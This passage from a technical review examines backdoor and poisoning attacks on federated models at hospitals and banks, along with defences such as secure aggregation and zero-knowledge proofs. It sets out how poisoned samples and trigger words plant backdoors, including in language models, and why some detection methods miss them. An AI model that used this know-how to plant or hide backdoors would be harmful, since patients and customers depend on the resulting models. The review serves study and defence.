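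The claim about professional software is weaker for hospitals than for banks. In Help Net Security's interview *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers, a security specialist at KU Leuven, said that both often run critical services on old systems and are favourite targets for ransomware. Banks accept some inconvenience for security, such as extra login steps and delays before a customer can raise a transfer limit, but hospitals relax some controls because a delay could harm a patient. Ward computers may stay logged in for a whole shift, and emergency access lets clinicians open a record immediately, with checks afterwards.

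Preuveneers's account, which was not about federated learning, makes data poisoning at a hospital more plausible but adds little support for model poisoning. An unattended ward computer might let someone edit a patient's record, but it wouldn't normally give access to the software that trains a shared model. Ransomware is more relevant to model poisoning, because attackers who encrypt a hospital's servers have clearly done more than steal information. However, ransomware attackers reveal themselves, whereas someone planting a backdoor over many rounds would have to stay hidden.

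The sceptics' argument that an attacker could use the same access in other ways applies well to hospitals, where an intruder who controls the computers can demand a ransom. That is quicker and more profitable than training a classifier to miss tumours. Hospitals are probably easier to attack than banks, but the incentive to plant a backdoor is much stronger at a bank, because a criminal can profit directly from one in a fraud model.

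Papers on attacks still assume that some organisations tamper with training, as *STAIN-FL* did in August 2026. If Shejwalkar and colleagues are right, the changed labels are the only realistic part of that attack.

Even professionally maintained software can reach a hospital with malicious code already in it. Abtahi and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders compromised a software company's build process and reached thousands of organisations through its product. That attack did not involve federated learning, but selecting participants at random or giving each a small share of the weight would not limit a similar attack through a supplier of training software.

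### Technicians with a few hundred images

Abtahi and colleagues avoid most of the sceptics' objections by assuming a much weaker attacker. Their typical insider has a routine hospital job, such as radiology technician, pathology worker, data analyst or research coordinator. The job lets this person add or change records, but they can't touch the model's code, the training computers or the finished system. The insider doesn't have to break into any system, so good software maintenance doesn't help much.

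From 41 earlier studies, they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number of samples matters rather than their share of the data. In their main example, 250 doctored images among a million make up 0.025% of the training set. They explain that training usually passes over the data three to five times, so the model processes doctored images 750 to 1,250 times in total, however many clean images there are.

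The paper applies these findings to eight hypothetical scenarios. In the federated one, an attacker compromises one of 20 to 50 institutions that train a pathology classifier together, and the shared model then misses certain rare cancers at all of them. The attacker does this by sending poisoned updates, which requires more access than a technician has.

Another scenario needs no insider. Between 200 and 500 people pose as patients for 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories, which software writes into their records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that recruiting them would cost $20,000 to $200,000. They know of no precedent and rate their confidence in this scenario as low. A conspiracy of several hundred people seems very hard to keep secret.

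Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law slows detection. A hospital would have to compare many people's records to find fake patients or coordinated tampering, and many institutions avoid such large analyses for fear of breaking HIPAA or the GDPR. However, both laws allow some processing for security or health care operations, and they call the obstacles "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

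The legal argument is most convincing for comparisons between institutions. A hospital that suspects a technician of adding white squares to its images can search its own archive without sending any data elsewhere. In a federation, much of the difficulty comes from the design, because the server never receives the scans, even where the law would allow it. The paper's estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and more than a year in the federated scenario, is expert judgement, since nobody has timed a real investigation.

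### Whether a few hundred samples are enough in a federation

The figure of 100 to 500 samples comes mainly from models trained on a single collection of data. Abtahi and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which supports the figure well in that setting. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, on poisoned examples mixed at random with different amounts of clean data. The amount of clean data made little difference to the attack's success.

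In a federation, each hospital trains on its own data, so the poisoned samples may all be at one hospital, whose update counts for a tenth of the average. A few hundred samples could plant the backdoor in that hospital's local model and still have no effect on the shared one.

Abtahi and colleagues do list a federated result, in which an attack using 250 samples at one malicious participant succeeded at least 60% of the time. They cite a 2023 paper on instruction tuning, which means training a language model on examples of requests and answers. They cite the same paper for language models outside federated learning, so the federated figure needs better support.

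Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) ran the most direct test in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. They trained two language models of about seven billion parameters to answer questions, using ten participants who all followed the rules. Some participants unknowingly held poisoned examples, in which a trigger word such as "Firstly" appeared in the question. The third column of the table assumes that all ten held equal amounts of data.

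| Participants with poisoned data | Poisoned share of their data | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | below 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | above 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | above 70% |

Poisoned samples spread over all ten participants worked better than twice as many concentrated in four, so the number of samples can't be the only thing that matters in a federation. When only one participant had poisoned data, the attack failed even though that participant's model was trained on every poisoned example 100 times, once in each of the 100 training rounds.

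This makes one of Abtahi and colleagues' examples look doubtful. They suggest that 250 poisoned samples among 20,000 at one of 50 institutions would be enough to plant a backdoor. That is 1.25% of the data at a participant with 2% of the weight, whereas the experiment's attack failed even with 10% of the data poisoned at a participant with 10% of the weight. The experiment used a language model that answers questions rather than a scan classifier, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a technician at one large hospital would need to poison many more images than Abtahi and colleagues imply.

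A determined attacker could do better than the single participant in this experiment. Only the risk of being noticed keeps a technician from poisoning more than 10% of the archive. In the eight-participant test with edited portraits described earlier, two attackers who poisoned 30% of their data succeeded most of the time. A few hundred images make up a large share of a small hospital's archive, so a small hospital may be a better place for this attack than a big one if all members have equal weight. If the server weights hospitals by their number of scans, the attacker loses most of that advantage.

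The experiment also points to a threat that contracts between members don't address. Zhao, Hu and Liu assume that an outsider publishes poisoned data and that honest participants download it. Citing earlier work, they put the cost of placing such data at no more than $100. *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes a defence for federations with poisoned examples scattered through their training data. Poisoned public data is a more obvious danger for language models, which people often train on public text, than for a classifier trained on a hospital's own scans. The evidence on such language models is still limited. In October 2026, *FedGraph* still described the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

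### No documented attack

Neither side of the dispute cites a real backdoor attack on a deployed federated system. Abtahi and colleagues say their scenarios are projections, not documented incidents, and the experiments by Shejwalkar, Chen, Zhao and their colleagues are all simulations. Neither side also relies on a survey of hospitals or banks that run federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues drew on discussions with experts, and Chen and colleagues recorded what software platforms offer, not what their users have experienced.

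The lack of known attacks is some evidence for the sceptics, but there have been few opportunities to observe one. In the review of 107 healthcare studies mentioned earlier, only ten reported real deployment across clinical sites. Even if somebody had checked all ten thoroughly and found no backdoor, the attack rate could still be as high as 26% per project at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A thorough check would have to look for triggers, because a project that monitors only its model's accuracy could miss a working backdoor.

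## Backdoor experiments on medical, financial and language data

Researchers have no real attack to study, so they simulate backdoors on the kinds of data that hospitals and banks hold. They have done this fairly often with medical images and language models, but hardly at all with financial records.

### Tissue images

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest backdoor success rates on medical images. They simulated five participants training CLIP, a vision–language model that labels an image by comparing it with short written descriptions. CLIP had already learned from 400 million image–text pairs, so the participants trained only its final classifying layer.

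The images came from three public collections: PathMNIST (bowel tissue), OrganAMNIST (organs on CT scans) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells). The researchers compared plain averaging with alternatives such as FedProx, which keeps each local model close to the shared one, and FedPer, a personalised method that gives each participant its own classifying layer. They ran the attack at three strengths, so some entries in the table are ranges.

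| Method | Images | Accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | OrganAMNIST | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Plain averaging | PathMNIST | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.93% |
| Plain averaging | TissueMNIST | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx | OrganAMNIST | 76.1% | 60.7–65.3% | 41.0–50.2% |
| FedProx | PathMNIST | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
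| FedProx | TissueMNIST | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–99.98% |
| FedPer | OrganAMNIST | 40.8% | 32.7–40.6% | 0% |
| FedPer | PathMNIST | 75.8% | 82.2–83.0% | 9.4–11.4% |
| FedPer | TissueMNIST | 46.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

The attack probably broke the model in the runs where its success rate under plain averaging was 99.93% and 100%, because clean accuracy was also low. A classifier that gives every image the attacker's label has a success rate of 100% without having a backdoor. On TissueMNIST, plain averaging and FedPer ended with the same clean accuracy, 32.07%, at all three strengths. This would be expected if both models gave every image the same label and that label was correct for 32.07% of the test images. A hospital would quickly notice a fall in accuracy from 85% to 19%.

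The FedPer results are also odd because participants share nothing they have trained, since by the paper's description the shared part of the model stays frozen and nobody exchanges the classifying layers. It is hard to see how an attacker could plant a backdoor in anyone else's model that way. The 0% on OrganAMNIST isn't strong evidence of protection either, because that model was right only 41% of the time before the attack and may rarely have predicted the attacker's label at all.

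The backdoor in the FedProx model trained on TissueMNIST is the most convincing of the nine. The attack succeeded almost every time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points, although the model was mediocre to begin with. Fime and colleagues don't report the trigger, the number of malicious participants or the success rate on an unattacked model, so readers can't judge whether the trigger could occur in a clinic. The researchers also tested two defences, but only against noise added to the inputs of a trained model.

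### Brain scans and marks that scanners leave

In *Multi-Patch Grid Attack*, Sudheer, Deepak and colleagues had ten simulated participants train a classifier to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI images. Two of the participants were malicious and added an artificial pattern of bright marks to 15% of their images, labelling those images as glioma, one of the three tumours.

Under plain averaging, the attack success rate reached 94.1%, and clean accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 86.3% without an attack. An unattacked model already gave the attackers' label to 27.4% of images with the pattern, so the attack added about 67 percentage points. After 15 rounds of training with only honest clients, the backdoor still worked 87% of the time.

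The result for a single attacker matters more to a consortium of ten hospitals. The success rate was 53% with one malicious participant, compared with 95.5% with two and 98% with three. If the background rate was again about 27%, one dishonest hospital added only about 26 percentage points. That is far below the headline figure, but it would still be a serious fault in a diagnostic model.

Sudheer and colleagues also tried seven defences. None of them brought the attack's success rate below 40% while keeping clean accuracy above 85% and reliably identifying the attackers. The exact figures may be unreliable, because they vary a lot between the paper's tables. With trimmed averaging, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, the success rate is 71% in one table and 99% in another.

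The pattern covers about 9% of the image. A scanner is unlikely to produce it by accident, and a radiologist who looked at the scan would probably see it, so the attacker would need access to image files that a computer reads before a radiologist does. The experiment shows that a backdoor can make a model mistake one type of tumour for another, which could lead to the wrong treatment. It doesn't show that a backdoor can hide a tumour, because the main dataset contains no scans of healthy brains.

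Other triggers do occur in clinics. *StealthMark* (2026) studies harmless backdoors that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. It tested how often natural features in ordinary medical images set off its detector. A black edge, which resembles marks that scanners leave, had a false activation rate above 40%. Text and small patches almost never caused false activations on one model, but other models remained prone to them.

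An attacker would want to avoid a trigger like the black edge, because it would lower clean accuracy and might expose the backdoor. It would also be worse for patients than the white square, because the model would misread their scans even if no one had altered the files.

Two older experiments used other kinds of medical image. In *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* (2024), the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on skin-lesion images while clean accuracy stayed above 70%. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) comes closest to the white square on a chest scan. One of four simulated institutions pasted a white square onto all its chest X-rays, but the shared model generated artificial X-rays, so the experiment provides little evidence about diagnosis.

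### Heart recordings and patient records

*SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (2024) tested a backdoor in a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The model sorted 8,528 recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The trigger was a short wave added to the signal, intended to make the model falsely report atrial fibrillation.

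The researchers divided the data among 100 participants, 20 of whom trained in each round, and used plain averaging with no defence. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Malicious participants | 10% of their data poisoned | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 22.8% | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| 30 of 100 | 24.2% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
| 50 of 100 | 17.0% | 47.9% | 71.0% |

The share of data each attacker poisoned mattered much more than the number of attackers. When attackers poisoned 10% of their data, 50 attackers did no better than 20. Clean accuracy was 70.2% without an attack and between 60.3% and 71.1% with one, so a drop in accuracy might have revealed some of these attacks.

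The same team also trained the model on pooled data. With 5% of the pooled recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time. In the federated test, 50 attackers each poisoned 10% of their data, which was also about 5% of all recordings, and the attack succeeded only 17% of the time. Averaging probably explains part of this difference. But the federated model had also learned much less, with a clean accuracy of 70% against 85% for the pooled model, and more training might have strengthened the backdoor.

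This exact wave wouldn't occur in a clinic, but ECG recordings often contain electrical interference. The experiment did not test whether such interference could trigger the backdoor.

The available tests on patient records use pooled data. The 2024 paper attacked models that predict whether intensive care patients will survive, using 17 measurements from the first 48 hours. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of 49,785 hospital admissions. The trigger made small changes to values that normally vary, such as blood pressure, but did not change sex or height. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack on one simple model succeeded 94% of the time. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) had already attacked mortality prediction with a trigger that imitates how medical variables behave.

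Such triggers are more plausible in a clinic than bright marks on an MRI scan, because each altered value could be genuine and would pass a check for impossible measurements. These papers don't test whether one hospital in ten could plant such a trigger in a shared model.

### Fraud, credit and money laundering

There is very little published evidence on backdoors in federated financial models, and much of it is description rather than experiment. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025), a survey, suggests that an attacker could make a fraud model ignore transactions from a certain account number. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), also a survey, describes a hypothetical bank that submits poisoned updates to create a "safe passage" for money laundering, or to make a credit model approve loans for chosen applicants. These scenarios are reasonable, but neither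 survey supports them with a measured success rate from a federation of banks. The closest substitute may be Chen and colleagues' attack on shopping records, which involve neither fraud nor laundering.

One reason is that federated learning for finance is a small field. Park, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Gradient Boosting for Financial Fraud Detection*, describe research on fraud detection as relatively limited, and *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) calls the use of federated models on payment networks underexplored. Existing work mostly measures detection and privacy. For example, *A Federated Approach to Scalable and Trustworthy Financial Fraud Detection* weights participants by the reliability of their updates and reports an AUC of 0.96 and privacy leakage of 1.5%, but neither figure measures the effect of a backdoor planted by a bank.

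A useful experiment would have to measure more than accuracy. If one payment in 1,000 is laundering, a model that clears every payment is 99.9% accurate but catches no laundering. The experiment would also have to report how often the model misses laundering without the attack, since a 40% success rate doesn't show that the backdoor works if the model already misses 40% of laundering.

The trigger should also be a payment that a criminal could make. A researcher can easily add a pattern to a table of numbers, but a launderer has to move real money through accounts that a bank has agreed to open.

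Existing datasets would allow such a test. *AMLgentex* (2025) provides data for 12 financial institutions in which only 1,850 accounts are involved in laundering, an average of about 154 per institution. A dishonest bank would need to relabel at most a few hundred accounts to change most of its laundering examples.

*Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) divides a synthetic payment network made by IBM among participants, each representing a group of banks. Each participant trains only on the labels of payments sent from its own banks and uses incoming payments as context. In a consortium that worked this way, a dishonest bank could label its outgoing laundering payments as legitimate, and no other participant would train on different labels for them.

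Banks have one advantage over hospitals. Both the sending and the receiving bank record a payment's amount, time and currency, so a bank that invented or altered payments would have records that don't match its partners'. The banks would have to compare records to detect this, which confidentiality rules may limit. Comparing records also wouldn't reveal false labels, because the payments themselves would be genuine.

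Vertical training suits credit scoring, where a lender might combine its own labels with data from other companies. An attacker who doesn't know the labels would need several triggers, and Zhao, Lu and colleagues found that some triggers seriously weaken one another. Every company must contribute to every prediction, so a lender that removed a suspected attacker would typically have to rebuild the whole system.

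### Language models trained by honest participants

Backdoor experiments on federated language models focus on instruction tuning, which means training on example questions and answers. Zhao, Hu and Liu's attack failed when only one participant in ten had poisoned data. They also tested giving poisoned examples to every participant, with a trigger in a tenth of all the examples. The trigger was either the word "Firstly" or a few meaningless strings of letters.

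The trigger worked on the finished models 92.8% to 99.5% of the time. The models answered 30% to 47% of ordinary questions correctly, and the researchers found that poisoning reduced this accuracy only slightly. A word like "Firstly" could occur in a doctor's question or a bank customer's message. The researchers also suggest that a distinctive format in medical records could serve as a trigger, but they didn't test one.

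To explain why honest participants can build a backdoor together, they split the averaged update into two parts. One points in the direction that strengthens the backdoor, and the other contains everything else. They then compare the two:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{backdoor}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{other}} \rVert^2}$$

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) is the squared length of $\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$, the part of the averaged update that points toward the backdoor, divided by the squared length of $\Delta_{\text{other}}$, the rest of the update. If these parts have lengths 3 and 4, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. Poisoned examples push every affected participant's update in the same direction, so the pushes add up in the average.

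In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples need little correction, and updates from affected participants begin to resemble the others. A server that began looking for suspicious updates late in training might therefore find few, even though the model already contained the backdoor. The server couldn't calculate the ratio itself, because estimating the backdoor's direction requires knowing which participants have poisoned data.

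This kind of poisoning defeats defences that look for a few bad participants. Krum favours an update that lies close to many others, and FreqFed groups updates to find suspicious ones. Both kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed above that point because most updates were then poisoned.

*ProtegoFed* tested the extreme case, in which all 25 participants had poisoned data. On three of its four datasets, each participant held 200 training examples, of which 20 were poisoned. The researchers tested each dataset with four kinds of trigger. Without a defence, the attack success rate was above 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations. Krum and FreqFed made almost no difference, as the rate was still above 90% in 12 combinations with Krum and 13 with FreqFed. However, when the trigger was a biblical writing style, several defences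 reduced the success rate on one dataset from 99% to about 20% or less.

Checking the examples themselves worked better, but participants struggled to do it alone. In a separate test, a filter designed for pooled data found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples when ten participants each applied it on their own. *ProtegoFed* lets participants compare summaries of their data before training, so that each can better recognize normal examples. It found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the success rate to 0% in all 16 combinations.

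This defence assumes that participants want to remove the poison, which is sensible if they all downloaded the same contaminated dataset. A dishonest hospital would skip the filter. The test also put the same trigger in a tenth of every participant's examples. That could happen if ten hospitals trained on one public collection of medical questions, but it is much less likely if each used only its own records.

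### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised all the language models tested to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

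The finding may not hold for a federated model if all 250 documents are at one hospital, because averaging can dilute their effect. Spreading them evenly, with 25 at each of ten hospitals, would be closer to ordinary training, but the number needed might still depend on how long each hospital trains between averages, which the 250-document experiments did not vary.

The result applies more directly to the model that a federation starts from, since few hospitals or banks would train a large language model from scratch. A few hundred poisoned documents from the internet could be enough to backdoor that starting model.

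### How the test data differ from real records

The brain-scan experiment imitated the differences between hospitals only by giving each participant a different mix of tumours. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* gives some idea of how large real differences can be. It used data from four centres to train a model that produces artificial CT scans, and data from a fifth to test it. Even without an attack, the average error was 122.9 units on the CT brightness scale at one centre and 68.5 at another. A defence that treats unusual results as suspicious would have to tolerate a gap that large. The attack in this study added noise to one centre's data, so it tested general damage to the model and not a backdoor.

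Image size and the mix of cases also matter. The MRI experiment used images of 64 by 64 pixels, far less detailed than the scans radiologists read. A mark that dominates an image that small may be a much weaker signal in a larger one. Nearly half of the images in the main dataset showed gliomas, the attackers' chosen label. In a screening programme, the great majority of scans are healthy, which could make "healthy" an easier label to plant.

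Confidentiality explains much of the gap, since researchers who study attacks can rarely get private records or permission to attack a working system. The 2024 healthcare paper found no poisoning studies for several medical tasks, including clinical coding, which turns a patient's notes into standard codes for billing and statistics.

Financial researchers often use artificial transactions for the same reason. The people who generate the data know which payments are laundering, so every label is correct unless they add errors on purpose. A real bank knows only about the laundering it has caught. Its records label the rest as legitimate, so even an honest bank trains the shared model to classify some laundering as normal business.

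## How encrypting updates hides backdoors, and ways to check them

If the server can read every hospital's update, it can easily find an attacker who multiplies an update by ten. But anyone who can read an update may also be able to reconstruct the patient records used to compute it. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates, so the server can no longer find the attacker. Several methods restore part of the server's ability to check updates, but each takes computing time or requires trust in another party.

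### How an update can reveal records

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from an update. A gradient is a list of numbers that measure how fast the model's error changes as each parameter changes. In the simplest form of federated learning, a participant computes one gradient from one batch of records and sends it to the server as its update.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) sorts the attacks into three families. In an optimisation-based attack, the server starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this fake image would produce, and adjusts the image until its gradient resembles the real one. It is looking for

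$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\bigl(g(x),\, g^{*}\bigr)$$

where $g^*$ is the gradient the hospital sent, $g(x)$ is the gradient of the guess $x$, and $d$ measures the difference between them. A generation-based attack restricts the guesses to images that an image-generating model could produce. An analytics-based attack calculates the records directly.

Direct calculation works best on models whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that each neuron in it receives every value in the record. Suppose such a model uses a patient's age and blood pressure. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the two values, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is above zero. If just one patient in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for its weights is $c \cdot x$, where $x$ is the patient's record and $c$ is a single number. The gradient for the bias is $c$, so the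 server can divide by it to recover $x$. If the server receives 1.4 and 3.0 for the weights and 0.02 for the bias, it can divide the first two numbers by the third to learn that the patient is 70 years old and has a blood pressure of 150.

When two patients activate the same neuron, their records mix. Suppose the server receives 1.9, 5.1 and 0.04 from another neuron. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives an age of 47.5 and a blood pressure of 127.5, which match neither patient. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to separate mixed records. The server already knows the 70-year-old's record and has its own copy of the model, so it can calculate that patient's contribution, which is 0.7, 1.5 and 0.01. Subtracting these leaves 1.2, 3.6 and 0.03, which reveals a 40-year-old with a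 blood pressure of 120. Each recovered record can expose others in the same way. The subtraction also requires the known patient's label, which the server finds by trying every possible label and keeping the one that fits the gradient.

### What recent tests found

With this method, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The server only read the gradient. When it could also alter the model's parameters, it recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred records on many of the datasets.

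These results depend on conditions that many federations don't meet. The participant sent the gradient of a single training step, whereas in federated averaging a participant usually takes many steps before sending an update. The network had a fully connected first layer, which most modern image classifiers don't have. In the tests without tampering, the network also had random starting parameters, as a model does in its first round of training.

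Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about images. They attacked five modern ImageNet classifiers with an optimisation-based method, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each update came from a single image, and the server knew the correct label. They recovered recognisable structure from only one classifier, Swin-T. The others yielded noise or, at best, traces of colour. Three object-detection models also resisted the attack when the participant trained them normally.

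Small design choices had a large effect. In ResNet18, a common network, changing the order of operations within each block decided whether the reconstructed images had any recognisable content. A consortium therefore can't assume that its own model is safe because a similar one resisted an attack. The study covers only servers that follow the protocol and excludes attackers who already have a model of what the participants' images look like. Most of its authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software and benefits from the results.

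Text leaked more in a test with a malicious server. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) had six simulated participants train a small language model on hospital reports and discharge summaries. The server added an extra module to the model before sending it out, then recovered 31% to 44% of the 32-token text sequences exactly from the returned gradients. Larger batches reduced the leakage only a little. With one way of splitting text into tokens, recovery accuracy on discharge summaries fell from 42.1% with 64 sequences per batch to 37.3% with 256.

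Parampottupadam and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound, since no defence was active. Their extra module made the model 1.4% larger, so a hospital that counted the parameters would have noticed it. Subtler tampering changes only the parameters' values. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that participants run statistical tests on those values before training, and argues that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems that do so.

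Tables of records are probably at greater risk than scans, because models for patient measurements or bank transactions often begin with a fully connected layer. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) reports perfect reconstruction of batches of up to 4,096 records, including tabular ones. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi point out that such attacks need several rounds of contact with the same participant, so they can't work on phones that take part only once. A hospital or bank that trains in every round would not have that protection.

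### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each update behind numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and −1. Each pair secretly agrees on a number, called a mask. A and B agree on 1, A and C on 2, and B and C on 3. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
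|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 and +2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | −1 and +3 | 5 |
| C | −1 | −2 and −3 | −6 |
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The server receives 5, 5 and −6, which add up to 4, just as the real updates do.

Masks this small would not hide an attack. If C's update were 40 instead of −1, its message would be 35 and would stand out. Real systems therefore choose random masks from a very large range and use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 1,000, every result lies between 0 and 999. If the masks are 307 for A and B, 612 for A and C, and 845 for B and C, the messages are 921, 541 and 542. They add up to 2,004, which wraps around to 4.

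If C's update is 40, its message is 583 instead of 542. Without the masks, the server can't tell which of these numbers hides an attack, because every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely whatever C's update is. The server does see the total of 45, which may raise suspicion but doesn't show which hospital is responsible. An attacker who sends updates of normal size for many rounds would also distort the total much less.

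If C loses its connection before sending its message, the pairwise masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. The hospitals prepare for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a certain number of pieces can restore it but fewer reveal nothing. In an example from *LightSecAgg* (2021), any two of three participants can restore the key behind a missing participant's masks. But if C is only slow, its message might arrive after the server has restored its masks, and the server could then read C's update. Each hospital therefore also adds a private mask. The other hospitals help the server remove a hospital's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or its private mask if it stayed, but never both.

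Secure aggregation can't hide two participants' updates from each other, and larger groups can leak information over time. If nine hospitals train in one round and all ten in the next, the difference between the two sums approximates the tenth hospital's update. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Armadillo* how a malicious server can also get round the protection by sending participants different models. They suggest that participants compare hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the models they received.

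Encrypting updates does not protect the model from a dishonest hospital. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that encrypted updates let an attacker submit any parameters at all. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that privacy protection makes it harder to establish afterwards who changed what. This obstacle is mathematical, so legal permission would not remove it. Abtahi and colleagues blamed slow detection on a different obstacle, privacy law.

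Many defences avoid the conflict between encrypting updates and inspecting them by assuming that the server can read the updates. For example, *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) proposes a system for hospitals that looks for unusual updates before combining them. Secure aggregation would prevent this check because it hides individual updates from the server.

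*SAFELearning* compromises between privacy and detection by having the server divide participants into random groups and examine part of each group's sum. If a consortium of ten were split into two groups of five, a malicious update would make up a fifth of its group's average instead of a tenth of the overall average. This makes it easier to notice, although the four honest updates in the group still partly hide it. Smaller groups would make the attacker easier to detect but give patients less privacy.

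### Proofs that a hidden update is small

A participant can also use a zero-knowledge proof to convince another party that a statement about its update is true without revealing anything else about the update. The statement is usually that the update is within a size limit. If the limit in the example were 5, hospital C could produce a valid proof for −1 but not for 40.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built such a system for a single server. Each participant makes a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment resembles a sealed envelope, in that the server can't see the number inside and the participant can't change it later. For a number $w$ and a random mask $r$, the commitment is $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

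$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The server can therefore combine the masked updates without unmasking any of them individually. Once it has the sum of the masks, it can compute the sum of the updates.

RoFL can limit either the largest entry in an update or the update's length. A participant could cheat a proof about length alone, because the arithmetic wraps around. With a modulus of 1,000, an entry of 100 has a square of 10,000, which wraps around to 0, so a very large update could appear to have a length of zero. Participants therefore also have to prove that each entry is small enough to prevent this.

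These proofs take a lot of time and bandwidth. For a model with about 262,000 parameters, a participant needed 157 seconds to prove the length of one update on a powerful computer and 514 seconds on a weaker one. It had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each participant's proofs. The times and upload sizes grow in proportion to the number of parameters. With ten million parameters, a modest size for a model that reads scans, each hospital would need about 100 minutes and upload almost three gigabytes in every round. Over 500 rounds, the proofs alone would take about five weeks.

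If the limit applies to single entries, checking a random sample of them makes the proof faster to create. The server chooses which entries participants must prove are within the limit only after they have committed to their updates. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack needs at least 0.5% of the entries to exceed the limit. Checking about 3,700 random entries would then miss the attack only once in 100 million attempts. In their test, this reduced the time to create the proof from 154 to 9 seconds. Participants still have to commit to every entry, so the upload hardly shrinks. The method also doesn't work for limits on an update's length, because an attacker could exploit the wrap-around with a single huge entry, which the random check would probably miss.

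*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets participants check one another's updates. Each participant splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into pieces and gives one piece to every other participant. Together they can verify the proof, but a small group of them can't reconstruct the update. By the paper's formula for correcting false pieces, a federation of ten hospitals could tolerate two dishonest ones. EIFFeL can apply any public rule that a computer can evaluate on one update at a time, such as a size limit or a comparison with an update from public data.

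With 100 participants, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round on a simple digit-reading task. According to Ma and colleagues, the amount of data each participant sends grows with the square of the number of participants. That would be a serious problem for thousands of phones but a much smaller one for ten hospitals.

Later systems mainly try to reduce the number of messages between the server and the participants. In 2023, Bell and colleagues published ACORN-detect, which only detects cheating, and ACORN-robust, which can also identify the cheaters. Ma and colleagues then developed Armadillo, partly at the bank JPMorgan. The table follows their comparison, and its third column counts message exchanges within a single training round.

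| System | What it can check | Exchanges per training round | If a participant cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any public rule for one update | 4 | The system removes its update |
| RoFL | Largest entry or length | 6 | The server has to abandon the round |
| ACORN-detect | Largest entry or length | 7 | The server has to abandon the round |
| ACORN-robust | Largest entry or length | 9 to 13 in the cases examined | The system removes its update |
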